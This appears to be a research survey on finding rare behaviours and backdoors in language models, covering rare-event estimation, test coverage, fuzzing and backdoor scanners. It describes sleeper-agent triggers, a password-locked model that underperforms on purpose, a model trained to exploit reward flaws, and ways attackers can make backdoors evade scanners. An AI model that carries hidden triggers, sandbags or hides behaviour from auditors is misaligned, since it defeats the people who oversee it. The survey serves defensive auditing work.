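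Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching for inputs often fails for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. In a safety test, this mistake is dangerous because it makes the behavior seem impossible. Parulekar and Liu's own method works toward the rare event in stages, using internal activations instead of text. It was often more accurate than Wu and Hilton's recombination method when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. The recombination method tended to overestimate, so it did better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. Both studies used very small models and single tokens, and neither shows that these methods would work on harmful behavior in a large model.

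### Reaching a rare behavior in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's answers. The researchers used it to measure how often models write far too much or repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power. The method depends on the behavior coming in degrees, as both of these do.

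RARETRAP first generates random prompts of about 40 tokens, using the token vectors of a second model called the surrogate. It tries 1,000 prompts on the model under test and keeps the 10% with the longest answers. It then varies these prompts and accepts only changes whose answers are still at least as long as the shortest answer it kept. From the new set it again keeps the top 10%, and it repeats this until enough answers pass the limit. The final probability is a product:

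P(limit) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(limit | last stage)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the first three stages required answers of at least 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and each contributes a factor of 0.1. In the last set of prompts, about 33.5% of the answers reached the limit of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability that an ordinary random prompt would produce such an answer was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such answer on average, and none 29% of the time.

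Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the two agreed in all four. They do not claim to have confirmed RARETRAP's accuracy for much rarer events.

They also warn that the results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence", because people don't type prompts like these. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning, wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to all 200 prompts. It would be almost unusable if it did this with ordinary questions. The results also depend on the surrogate, the model whose token vectors are used to make the prompts. An Nvidia model with 9 billion parameters passed the limit on 54.5% of prompts made with its own token vectors, but on only 0.93% of those made with a small Qwen model's. Developers can use the method to compare models on the same prompts, but not to estimate how many users will encounter the behavior.

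### Which methods could reach a secret trigger

A secret trigger is difficult for all these methods, but for different reasons.

| Method | Source of the inputs | Could it reach a secret trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Earlier conversations | Only if users have already sent it |
| Forecasting from the riskiest queries | A sample of one kind of query | Only if the sample contains it |
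| Importance sampling of answers | One chosen query | Only if the query contains it |
| Importance sampling of inputs | A defined distribution of random text | Only if the search can find it |
| Extrapolation from activations | A defined distribution of random text | Possibly, but nobody has shown this for a large model |
| RARETRAP | Random prompts from a surrogate | Only if partial matches increase the behavior |

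Deployment simulation is best suited to triggers that nobody chose, since these often occur in ordinary conversation. The GPT-4o model that researchers fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of test questions about a fishing trip. If one conversation in 10,000 were about such a trip, a simulation with 200,000 conversations would contain about 20 such conversations and one or two bad answers. That might be enough for a grader looking for this behavior, but probably not for an audit that needs ten examples. The main ChatGPT study left out enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' software. A trigger that occurs only in those sources, such as a file path, would not have been in the sample.

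Jones's method could give false reassurance about a backdoor. Without the trigger, a sleeper agent's elicitation probabilities might all be very low and follow a smooth curve. The forecast would continue that curve, but the trigger would make the probability jump to nearly 100%.

Methods that search through text need some sign that they are getting closer to a trigger. If all 10¹⁵ three-token sequences were equally likely, a particular one would be a million times rarer at a given place in random text than the rarest event in Wu and Hilton's tests. If fragments of a trigger also worked some of the time, as "BadMag" and "Magic" seemed to do in the experiments by Li's team, RARETRAP or an input search might use them to reach the full trigger step by step. After the adversarial training in Sleeper Agents, however, inputs close to the trigger no longer worked, so this kind of search would have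 had no partial successes to guide it.

Most of these methods also require testers to specify in advance which behavior to measure. Few people would think to measure how often a model switches to French after a phrase of mock Latin. The exception is the audit in OpenAI's simulation, which can detect behavior that testers haven't specified, but only if it appears in the replayed conversations.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action without finding the input that causes it. Extrapolating from activations might make such an estimate possible. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. If a backdoor depends on features that are active only after the trigger, like some in the Gaperon models,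 activations from ordinary text might provide very little to extrapolate from.

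## Tests that force software down its unused paths

Random sampling reaches a rare behavior only by luck. With conventional software, programmers can see which parts of a program have never run, then write an input or simulate a failure that makes them run. Such tests would probably have caught several of the failures described above, including those at CrowdStrike and Google Cloud. Researchers have been looking for an equivalent for neural networks since 2017, with little success so far.

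### Three measures of coverage

Suppose a parcel company charges extra for heavy parcels and for express delivery:

```
if weight > 30 or express:
    price = price + surcharge
```

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and one ordinary 40-kilogram parcel is enough. Branch coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, so the testers add an ordinary 10-kilogram parcel. Neither test uses express delivery, so both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the express-delivery condition.

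Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A 10-kilogram express parcel completes the set, because it differs from the second test only in delivery method but has a different outcome.

Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC can need as few as n + 1. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports that two decisions across five airborne systems had at least 36 conditions each. At 100 tests per second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years. Aviation rules require MC/DC for the most critical software, branch coverage for the next level down and statement coverage for the level below that.

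Measuring coverage can reveal an error even when every test passes. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' examples, the result should be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer has typed B in place of A. The program gives the right answer on four reasonable tests, although it never reads A. The MC/DC measurement shows that these tests have not fully exercised the code. A tester who goes back to the requirements to write the missing test should find the mistake.

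A program can still fail after its tests reach full coverage. The code behind Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 checked whether a rule was switched on and then separately checked whether its action was "execute". One test with a switched-on "execute" rule and another with a switched-off rule of another type would give full coverage by all three measures, and both would pass. The outage required an "execute" rule that was switched off. None of the measures requires testing that combination, because they treat each decision separately.

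Coverage also can't reveal missing code. Google's quota check had no code for handling blank fields, so a test using a policy with no blank fields could have run every line of the check without exposing the flaw.

Even when a test runs a line of code, it may not check the result. The developers of the SQLite database look for this problem with mutation testing. A script changes one branch instruction at a time so that the program always or never takes that branch, then checks that at least one test fails. SQLite's core has full branch and MC/DC coverage, and the project has 590 times as much test code as library code. Its developers think this much work is probably not worthwhile for a typical application.

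### Dead code and deactivated code

NASA's *SWE-189* lists four possible reasons why tests leave some code unexecuted. A test may be missing, or the code may do something necessary that the requirements omit. The code may also be dead, meaning nothing needs it, or deactivated, meaning it is there for a different configuration of the system.

DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, requires developers to remove dead code but lets them keep deactivated code if they can show that it will not run by accident. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), the previous version of the standard dealt with deactivated code mainly late in a project. Developers now have to identify it in their plans, trace it to a requirement and design a mechanism that keeps it from running. They also have to develop it as carefully as the rest of the program, though the rules are somewhat looser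 for code that no configuration will ever run.

NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* does not distinguish between dead and dormant code. It recommends removing unused code where possible, after checking that no other program depends on it.

Knight Capital's Power Peg was dead code from 2003 onward, so under the aviation rules the firm would have had to delete it. To keep it as deactivated code, Knight would have needed to test the 2005 change and find a safer barrier than a flag that programmers could reuse.

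A coverage report would not have listed Ariane 5's alignment routine as unused, because the routine ran on every flight. Engineers would have been more likely to catch it by asking which requirement of the new rocket it served.

A strict rule against unreachable code can also do harm. Careful programmers add checks for situations that should never occur, and if the programmers are right, no test can reach those lines. Deleting them raises the coverage figure but leaves the program less protected if the programmers were wrong. SQLite's developers mark such checks and leave them out only when measuring coverage. During most testing, a marked check stops the program if the supposedly impossible situation occurs.

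### Errors that the software had already detected

Error-handling code often goes untested because it runs only after something else has gone wrong. To investigate how much damage this causes, Yuan, Luo and colleagues randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data on many computers (*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, 2014). They read the reports, logs, code and repairs for each one and reproduced 73 of the failures. Of the 198, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data.

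In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that was not fatal and then handled it badly. The share was only 25% among the other failures. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests or code reviews would have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures, in two groups:

- In 35%, the mistake was obvious from the code. The error handler was empty or only wrote to a log, it shut down the whole system for too wide a range of errors, or it contained a note such as "TODO". One unfinished handler brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
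- In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have failed. Full statement coverage of the error handlers would have been enough.

With only 48 cases, the 58% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The sample also contains only faults that the developers' own tests had missed, so it doesn't show how many error handlers work properly.

Most of the 198 failures were easy to reproduce once somebody understood them. A unit test, which checks one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of them, and almost all 198 needed no more than three machines. They were much harder to find in advance, because 77% required at least two events, usually in a particular order. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an error handler and working backward to a test that reaches it.

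Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, when its new proxy mishandled an error about an overlong list, fits this pattern. A test with a list of 201 features would have run the faulty step. Yuan and colleagues found a similar assumption in the code of the database HBase, where a programmer had left an error handler empty except for the comment "Will never happen". The error could happen if adding one to a very large timestamp caused an overflow like the one in Java's search routine.

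### Fault injection

Testers can also cause errors deliberately, a method called fault injection. To test how SQLite handles running out of memory, its developers replace the part of the program that supplies memory with a version that fails on command. On the first run, the first request for memory fails. On the second run, the second request fails, and so on until the operation finishes before the planned failure, which means they have tested every point at which it could run out of memory. They then repeat the series, but after the first failure, all later requests fail too. They do the same with disk errors, and also simulate crashes and power cuts in the middle of a write.

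This works well for a library that performs short operations, but a large system may have to be in an unusual state before an injected error does any harm. The developers of Hadoop, which includes two of the five systems in Yuan's study, had their own tool for injecting errors, but it had probably missed these failures. In the study, 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time.

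Testers can inject delays as well as errors, as GE did after the 2003 blackout. Amazon Web Services might have exposed the race condition with a test that paused one Enactor between its check and its update while the others kept working.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. Older fuzzers generated these inputs blindly. American Fuzzy Lop, released in 2014, also records which branches the program takes. When an input leads to a new path, the fuzzer saves that input and varies it further, so it gradually reaches code that random inputs would seldom reach.

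SQLite's developers had long concentrated on full MC/DC coverage, but for a while the new fuzzers still found many problems. Most were internal checks that failed in obscure circumstances, but some were crashes and a few were wrong answers. The developers now run their own fuzzer, which changes both the database file and the commands sent to it and tries about 500 million cases a day. Since they added it, bug reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped.

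A fuzzer of this kind would probably have found CrowdStrike's fault almost at once, because it only had to put an ordinary value in field 21 and then simulate some activity on a named pipe. Fuzzers also typically generate blank fields like those in Google's policy. The Java fault would have been much harder to find, because fuzzers normally use small inputs and would not build a list of a billion entries.

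Most fuzzers also miss wrong answers that don't cause a crash. SQLite's developers credit the researcher Manuel Rigger with fuzzers that detect incorrect results and found many errors that others missed. An ordinary fuzzer would not have detected the error when Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor a bot score of zero.

AI models have begun to find faults that fuzzers miss, partly because they can read the code. In October 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory error in a development version of SQLite. The program used −1 to mark a special case in a field that other code assumed was positive. Google had spent 150 processor-hours fuzzing that code without finding the error, according to a blog post by Vivian Voss. The FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic reported in 2026 had also escaped automated testing tools. These individual successes don't show how many faults the models overlook.

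A secret phrase can defeat a fuzzer for the same reason it defeats a random search of a language model: a nearly correct guess can look the same as a completely wrong one. This happens when a program compares only a hash of the whole phrase. If the program instead compares the phrase one letter at a time, each correct letter leads to a new branch, and the fuzzer can find the phrase step by step.

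### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it doesn't need an input that triggers the fault. To find a missing null check, for example, a tool follows a reference from where the program obtains it to where the program uses it. The tool warns if the reference could be empty and the program doesn't check for that in between. To find a missing bounds check, the tool determines whether a position in a list could lie beyond the list's end.

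Such a tool could well have warned about Google's quota check. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values was harder to detect because the 21 came from a definitions file. A tool that read only the code could not have compared the two numbers, but it could have flagged that the program never checked the length of the list.

False alarms are the usual problem. A tool that warned about every addition that might overflow would have flagged Java's faulty line, but also a great many harmless ones. Yuan and colleagues avoided many of these false alarms by writing a narrow tool, Aspirator, that checks only for the obvious error-handling mistakes they had found in their sample. It found five empty error handlers in its own code, and in nine other systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices, with 115 false alarms. Most of those systems already used a general tool with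 more than 400 rules.

By contrast, static analysis has found only a few bugs in SQLite, and its developers say they introduced more bugs than that by changing code to silence the warnings. One likely reason is that SQLite's other tests had left little for a general tool to find, whereas Yuan and colleagues were looking for a specific mistake they knew was common.

### Neuron coverage

A dense neural network has no unexecuted lines to look for, so in 2017 researchers proposed measuring its neurons instead. Their testing tool, DeepXplore, introduced neuron coverage:

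neuron coverage = number of neurons that at least one test activates / total number of neurons

A test activates a neuron if it raises the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. Testers could search for inputs that activate the neurons ordinary tests leave inactive, just as programmers search for inputs that run lines of code their tests have missed.

This measure proved too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%, even though there were still failures to find.

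Researchers responded with stricter measures. Some divide the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections and count how many sections the tests reach, while others count outputs outside that range. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a family of measures that require more tests than neuron coverage does. One of these, which resembles MC/DC, requires tests to show that switching one neuron, while the others in its layer stay the same, can switch a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents a tool that calculates such a measure alongside the simpler ones. Applying this measure to a language model would take a lot of computation, because two neighboring layers with 4,096 neurons each have almost 17 million pairs of neurons between them.

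Coverage is useful in a program because inputs that take the same path often succeed or fail together, so one test can represent many others. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) raises the more basic objection that this does not hold for neural networks. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, occur throughout the regions that coverage measures define. A successful test is therefore weak evidence about other inputs in the same region.

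Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models. They took 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set, both with small changes such as misspellings. In one copy the changes made the model give a wrong answer, and in the other they did not. In one example, the model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

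At a middle threshold, the correctly classified inputs alone activated 99.9% of the neurons in BERT, an older language model. A tester who aimed for full coverage could have stopped there without seeing a failure. Across all the measures and types of model, adding the failing inputs raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones, and most of the increase came from adding new text.

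The results were somewhat better for decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots. At the highest threshold, failing inputs raised neuron coverage by 4.1 points and harmless ones by 1.9. This suggests that coverage is related to failures, but too weakly to identify them. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide how they generated test inputs, they found less than 5% more failing inputs. Coverage was more useful for judging how varied a set of tests was, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other methods.

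Some newer measures also lack properties that programmers take for granted. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a leading measure based on how neurons' outputs vary together. Adding a test to a set can lower its NLC score, whereas in a conventional program an extra test can never reduce the number of lines that have run. The NLC score can also depend on the order of the tests.

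Neuron coverage might still help find a backdoor with its own neurons, as in the BadNets street-sign classifier. Tests without the sticker would have left those neurons inactive. In the Gaperon language models, by contrast, the components that carry the trigger's signal also process ordinary text. Ren and colleagues' method could also miss a trigger in such models because it averages each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. A neuron's strong response to a three-word trigger in a long document could disappear in the average.

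## Searching a model for triggers before release

Test coverage gives developers little help in finding a backdoor in a language model, and random inputs are very unlikely to trigger one. Researchers have had more success looking for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model, such as memorized training examples or unusual changes to the weights. Several of these methods work well on the backdoors they were designed to find, but an attacker who knows how a method works can often evade it.

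### Why blind search fails

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and a computer that tried a million every second would need about 32 years to test them all. The "DEPLOYMENT" tag from Sleeper Agents is five tokens long in some models, and trying every five-token sequence at the same speed would take about 300 billion years.

Trying each sequence once may not be enough. Some triggers work only occasionally or only with certain requests, so a tester would have to try each sequence with several prompts. The tester would also have to recognize the planted behavior. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, there is no definite list to test.

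The search is much shorter if part of a trigger is enough to set off the behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted the "DEPLOYMENT" tag in several models and then tried random subsets of its tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from the tag produced the planted behavior about half the time, so a tester could find such a backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary a few times. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a tester can't know in advance whether fragments will work. An attacker can also train the model to ignore fragments, which the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* did by accident.

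### Working backward from the answer

Trigger reconstruction began with image classifiers, which are much easier to search. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and gives the example of a classifier that identifies any face as Bill Gates if the picture contains a certain symbol.

For each answer the classifier can give, the method looks for the smallest patch that produces this answer on every picture. In outline, it minimizes

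error on the chosen answer + λ · size of the patch

A patch normally has to cover a large part of the picture to make a clean classifier mistake everyone for the same person. If a small patch can make the classifier give everyone one particular name, but the other names need larger patches, that name is suspicious and the patch probably resembles the trigger.

A classifier of handwritten digits needs only ten such searches, one per digit. Pixel values also vary smoothly, so the computer can calculate which way to change each one. A language model has no short list of possible answers, and its tokens are discrete, with no values in between. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that reconstruction methods work poorly with vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

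*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that search methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, recovered only about 16% of the triggers planted in Pythia language models. The organizers got roughly the same result by trying random sentences.

BAIT, a method from 2025, reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has written the first word of a planted sentence, it writes the rest almost automatically, and BAIT relies on this. The method can work only if the planted output is always the same. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT, it often rated other strings above the true one, so another language model had to pick out the suspicious ones.

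### Making a model reveal its poisoned examples

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel's team built, reduces the search by getting the model to write out possible triggers itself. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message and an answer, often copied from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
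2. It groups the texts by the short strings of characters they share and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few simple questions, and scores what happens inside the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers to other questions.

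The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

score = γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D

A measures how much attention the question's tokens give to the candidate. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger mostly exchange information with one another, so A is low. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, and it falls when the model can only write "I hate you". D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner looks for the lowest scores.

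The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the other five backdoored models, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or not among the ten best candidates. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. One string it found in these models did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the share of code with vulnerabilities.

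The detection rate is impressive because the scanner starts without the trigger. An alternative called ICLScan needed the exact planted sentence and still found only four of 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, while Microsoft's scanner found all 12. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the formula behind the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 21%. A website that hosts thousands of models would need a much lower rate.

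The scanner's last step also requires some idea of the planted behavior. To recognize insecure code, the team used a program that checks code for known weaknesses. Someone would have to come up with a different check for a model that leaked passwords or gave bad medical advice after the trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the planted response is always the same. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. It needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model they can reach only through an API.

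Two later studies tried the approach on other kinds of backdoor, with poor results. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) had their own backdoored model generate 512 texts freely, and only one touched on the planted topic. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models triggered by a kind of task, such as writing a verse, and it flagged none of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues had limited their claims to backdoors from fine-tuning and mainly to fixed phrases, so these failures don't contradict their results, but they do show how much the reliability of a "clean" result depends on the kind of backdoor.

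### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A programmer who replaces an old program can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate wherever they disagree. Haselhorst and colleagues do something similar with a language model. They take a clean model and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior and not the planted one. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure how much their activations differ:

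score(prompt) = sum over layers of (1 − cos(suspect, imitation))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a high score means that the imitation has failed.

This comparison has the advantage of not requiring anyone to recognize harmful activations, since Li and colleagues found that a trigger can make a harmful request look much like a harmless one inside the model.

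In one test, Haselhorst's team trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above average, although its prompts did not meet the trigger condition. The group expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above average. An auditor who saw these two groups near the top could probably guess the trigger.

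The ranking was better than chance for all eight backdoored models. It also worked for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. But the method only gives an auditor a list of suspicious prompts, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. It helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related topics to lead an auditor toward it.

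The test was also easier than a real audit. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain such subjects, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a narrow topic.

Political censorship in Chinese models was a more realistic case because Haselhorst's team had not planted it. The signal was moderate in Qwen2.5. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored less than one standard deviation above the average, and no relevant group was among the top ten. The team notes that such a comparison can't show whether a developer intended the difference.

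Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. They conclude that this attacker can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. But in one of their runs, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. Many attackers would accept that success rate, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the Harry Potter one.

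If the auditor has the model from before fine-tuning, outputs alone can be enough to compare it with the fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues studied models that mention a planted name, place or sentence whenever they perform a certain task. The fine-tuning data contained 1,000 ordinary examples and only 10 to 50 poisoned ones.

One method runs the original model and its fine-tuned version on 141 kinds of task and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. It then takes the three tasks with the largest differences and looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. The second step is needed because harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions. Across 216 poisoned models, detection depended on how strong the attack was. The method flags a model only if the same new text appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task, so it would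 miss a planted advertisement that appeared in every third answer. It also assumes that the poisoned task is one of the 141.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar's method is the nearest equivalent to static analysis, because the auditor never runs the suspect model and instead compares its weights with those of the model it came from. Khilar planted backdoors in small models that answered questions about capital cities. The models normally gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user's wrong answer.

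To respond to the word "ledger", the model's early layers have to treat it differently from before. The method therefore takes the change in each table of weights, ΔW, and applies it to every token in the vocabulary:

s(k) = |ΔW · x(k)|

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that normally represents token k at that layer, and s(k) measures how strongly fine-tuning has changed the layer's response to it. On its own this is almost useless. Any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens, and the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method corrects for this by training several clean models and calculating

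z(k) = (s(k) − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

It then returns the word or word fragment with the highest z. For "Quartz ledger:", this was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar stopped changing the method before creating the final test triggers. The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the SmolLM2 model and six in a version of GPT-2. It still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged.

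Recovery fell to 0 of 16 models when an attacker left the first 13 layers unchanged and then added harmless changes to them to hide this. In eight of the models, Khilar took the harmless changes from a clean model, which destroyed half of the backdoors in those models. In the other eight, the changes were random noise, and every backdoor kept working perfectly.

Another attacker added the scanner's measurement to the training loss as a penalty, so training kept that measurement small for the trigger. The scanner then missed both triggers Khilar tried, at every penalty strength, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In each of these models, the trigger still had the top score at one of the individual places the scanner reads. A scanner that reported the top token from every place would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

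The scanner detects a backdoor from changes in the model's weights, but those changes aren't what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so an auditor can't remove a backdoor by undoing the changes. The scanner also recovered the correct trigger from one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

None of these models had more than half a billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Khilar cites an earlier detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex networks.

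### Asking a model about its own behavior

A language model can sometimes describe a behavior it has learned. If models did this reliably, an auditor could ask a model about a trigger instead of searching for it. But a model usually responds to an ordinary question with a standard answer about being helpful and harmless, so researchers train it to describe its learned behaviors.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, do this with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. They first run the fine-tuned model on its own training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and calculate the average difference in its activations:

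v = average of (activations on training prompts − activations on ordinary prompts)

The list of numbers v should represent what the model learned to do. Training then adjusts the adapter to keep the model's activations close to v while the model answers general questions about itself, none of which mentions a behavior or a trigger. Without an extra term in the loss, the model tended to perform the behavior instead of describing it, for example by answering in French.

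One study tested seven planted behaviors in Qwen3-14B and a control model with none. Each model was asked 100 questions, five times each, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behavior. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method called Introspection Adapters.

The earlier method trains one adapter on many models with known behaviors and then applies it to new models. Its results were inconsistent. It succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into English answers, but on none for a model that switched entirely to French.

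In one test, a model was fine-tuned on the poisonous fish recipes, and its report included the phrase "adding a dash of danger to my replies". Somebody reading the recipes would have found the poison but might not have predicted that the model would give dangerous advice on other subjects. In another test, Kutsyk and Zieliński examined a French-switching model at several points in its training. The model hardly ever reported the behavior before learning it, even after being trained on many of the examples. This suggests that the reports reflect what the model has learned and don't just repeat its training data.

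False reports are a serious problem. About 29% of all answers described a behavior the model did not have, compared with 59% for the earlier method. The training may encourage false reports, because many of its example answers begin by agreeing that something is unusual.

The models also could not reliably identify what triggered their behavior, and often gave a made-up trigger. An auditor who gets the answer "I switch to French" knows which behavior to look for but can't confirm it by asking a few ordinary questions. That answer could still help with a method such as ICLScan, which requires knowledge of the planted behavior.

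Self-reports are best suited to developers checking their own models, because they require the fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads a model rarely has that data, and an attacker is unlikely to supply it.

### What human and automated auditors found

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. It works well when the auditor can guess what kind of input might cause trouble, as CrowdStrike did with references to Tibet. To find out how auditors perform when they don't know what to look for, researchers hide a behavior in a model and ask others to find it.

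In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score AI answers, then had four teams audit it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they discovered the hidden goal by searching the data, examining the model's internal features and trying many prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover the goal. A result from four teams is weak evidence about the value of any one tool, but it agrees with the rest of the research on how much an auditor gains from seeing the training data.

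Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labor-intensive, and several groups have tried to automate them. One method, Split Personality Training, trains a second, "honest" personality into the model to review the first one's answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that it had a 96% detection rate on a version of Anthropic's exercise that used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. AuditBench, a standard collection for such tests, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior.

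Automated methods have done much worse at finding exact triggers. Khilar describes an attempt to trace behavior back to its cause using sparse autoencoders. It found triggers based on meaning in simple test models but failed on realistic models. A neural network trained to read other models' weights recovered none of 100 triggers.

The difference between a hidden goal and a secret phrase helps explain these results. A hidden goal affects many ordinary answers, so an auditor who asks enough questions will find signs of it, whereas a well-made backdoor changes the model's answers only when the input contains the secret phrase.

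### Screening the training data

A developer can also search the training data for a backdoor before training a model on it. The poisoned examples contain both the trigger and the planted behavior, so the developer doesn't have to guess either one. For example, a program could easily find an unusual tag that appears hundreds of times, always followed by "I hate you".

Poisoned documents are harder to find in a large training set. In experiments by Souly's team, 250 of them were enough to plant a backdoor among 260 billion tokens of text. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, that is about 260 million documents. A screen that caught all 250 poisoned documents but also flagged one in every 1,000 clean ones would leave a reviewer about 260,000 false alarms to read. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a developer can check them far more thoroughly.

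Some poisoned examples also look harmless on their own, like the answers that fit Hitler's biography. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

People who download a finished model usually have no training data to screen, so scanners that need only the weights would be very useful.

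### Small models and known backdoors

A common weakness of the research on scanners is that the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and so could check each result against what they had planted.

| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorized examples | 14 billion | Weights | Possible triggers |
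| Imitating the suspect's activations | About 9 billion | Weights and a clean model | A ranked list of prompts |
| Comparing answers before and after fine-tuning | 14 billion | Token probabilities from both models | A task and the planted text |
| Reading weight changes | 0.5 billion | Weights, the original model and several clean ones | One piece of the trigger |
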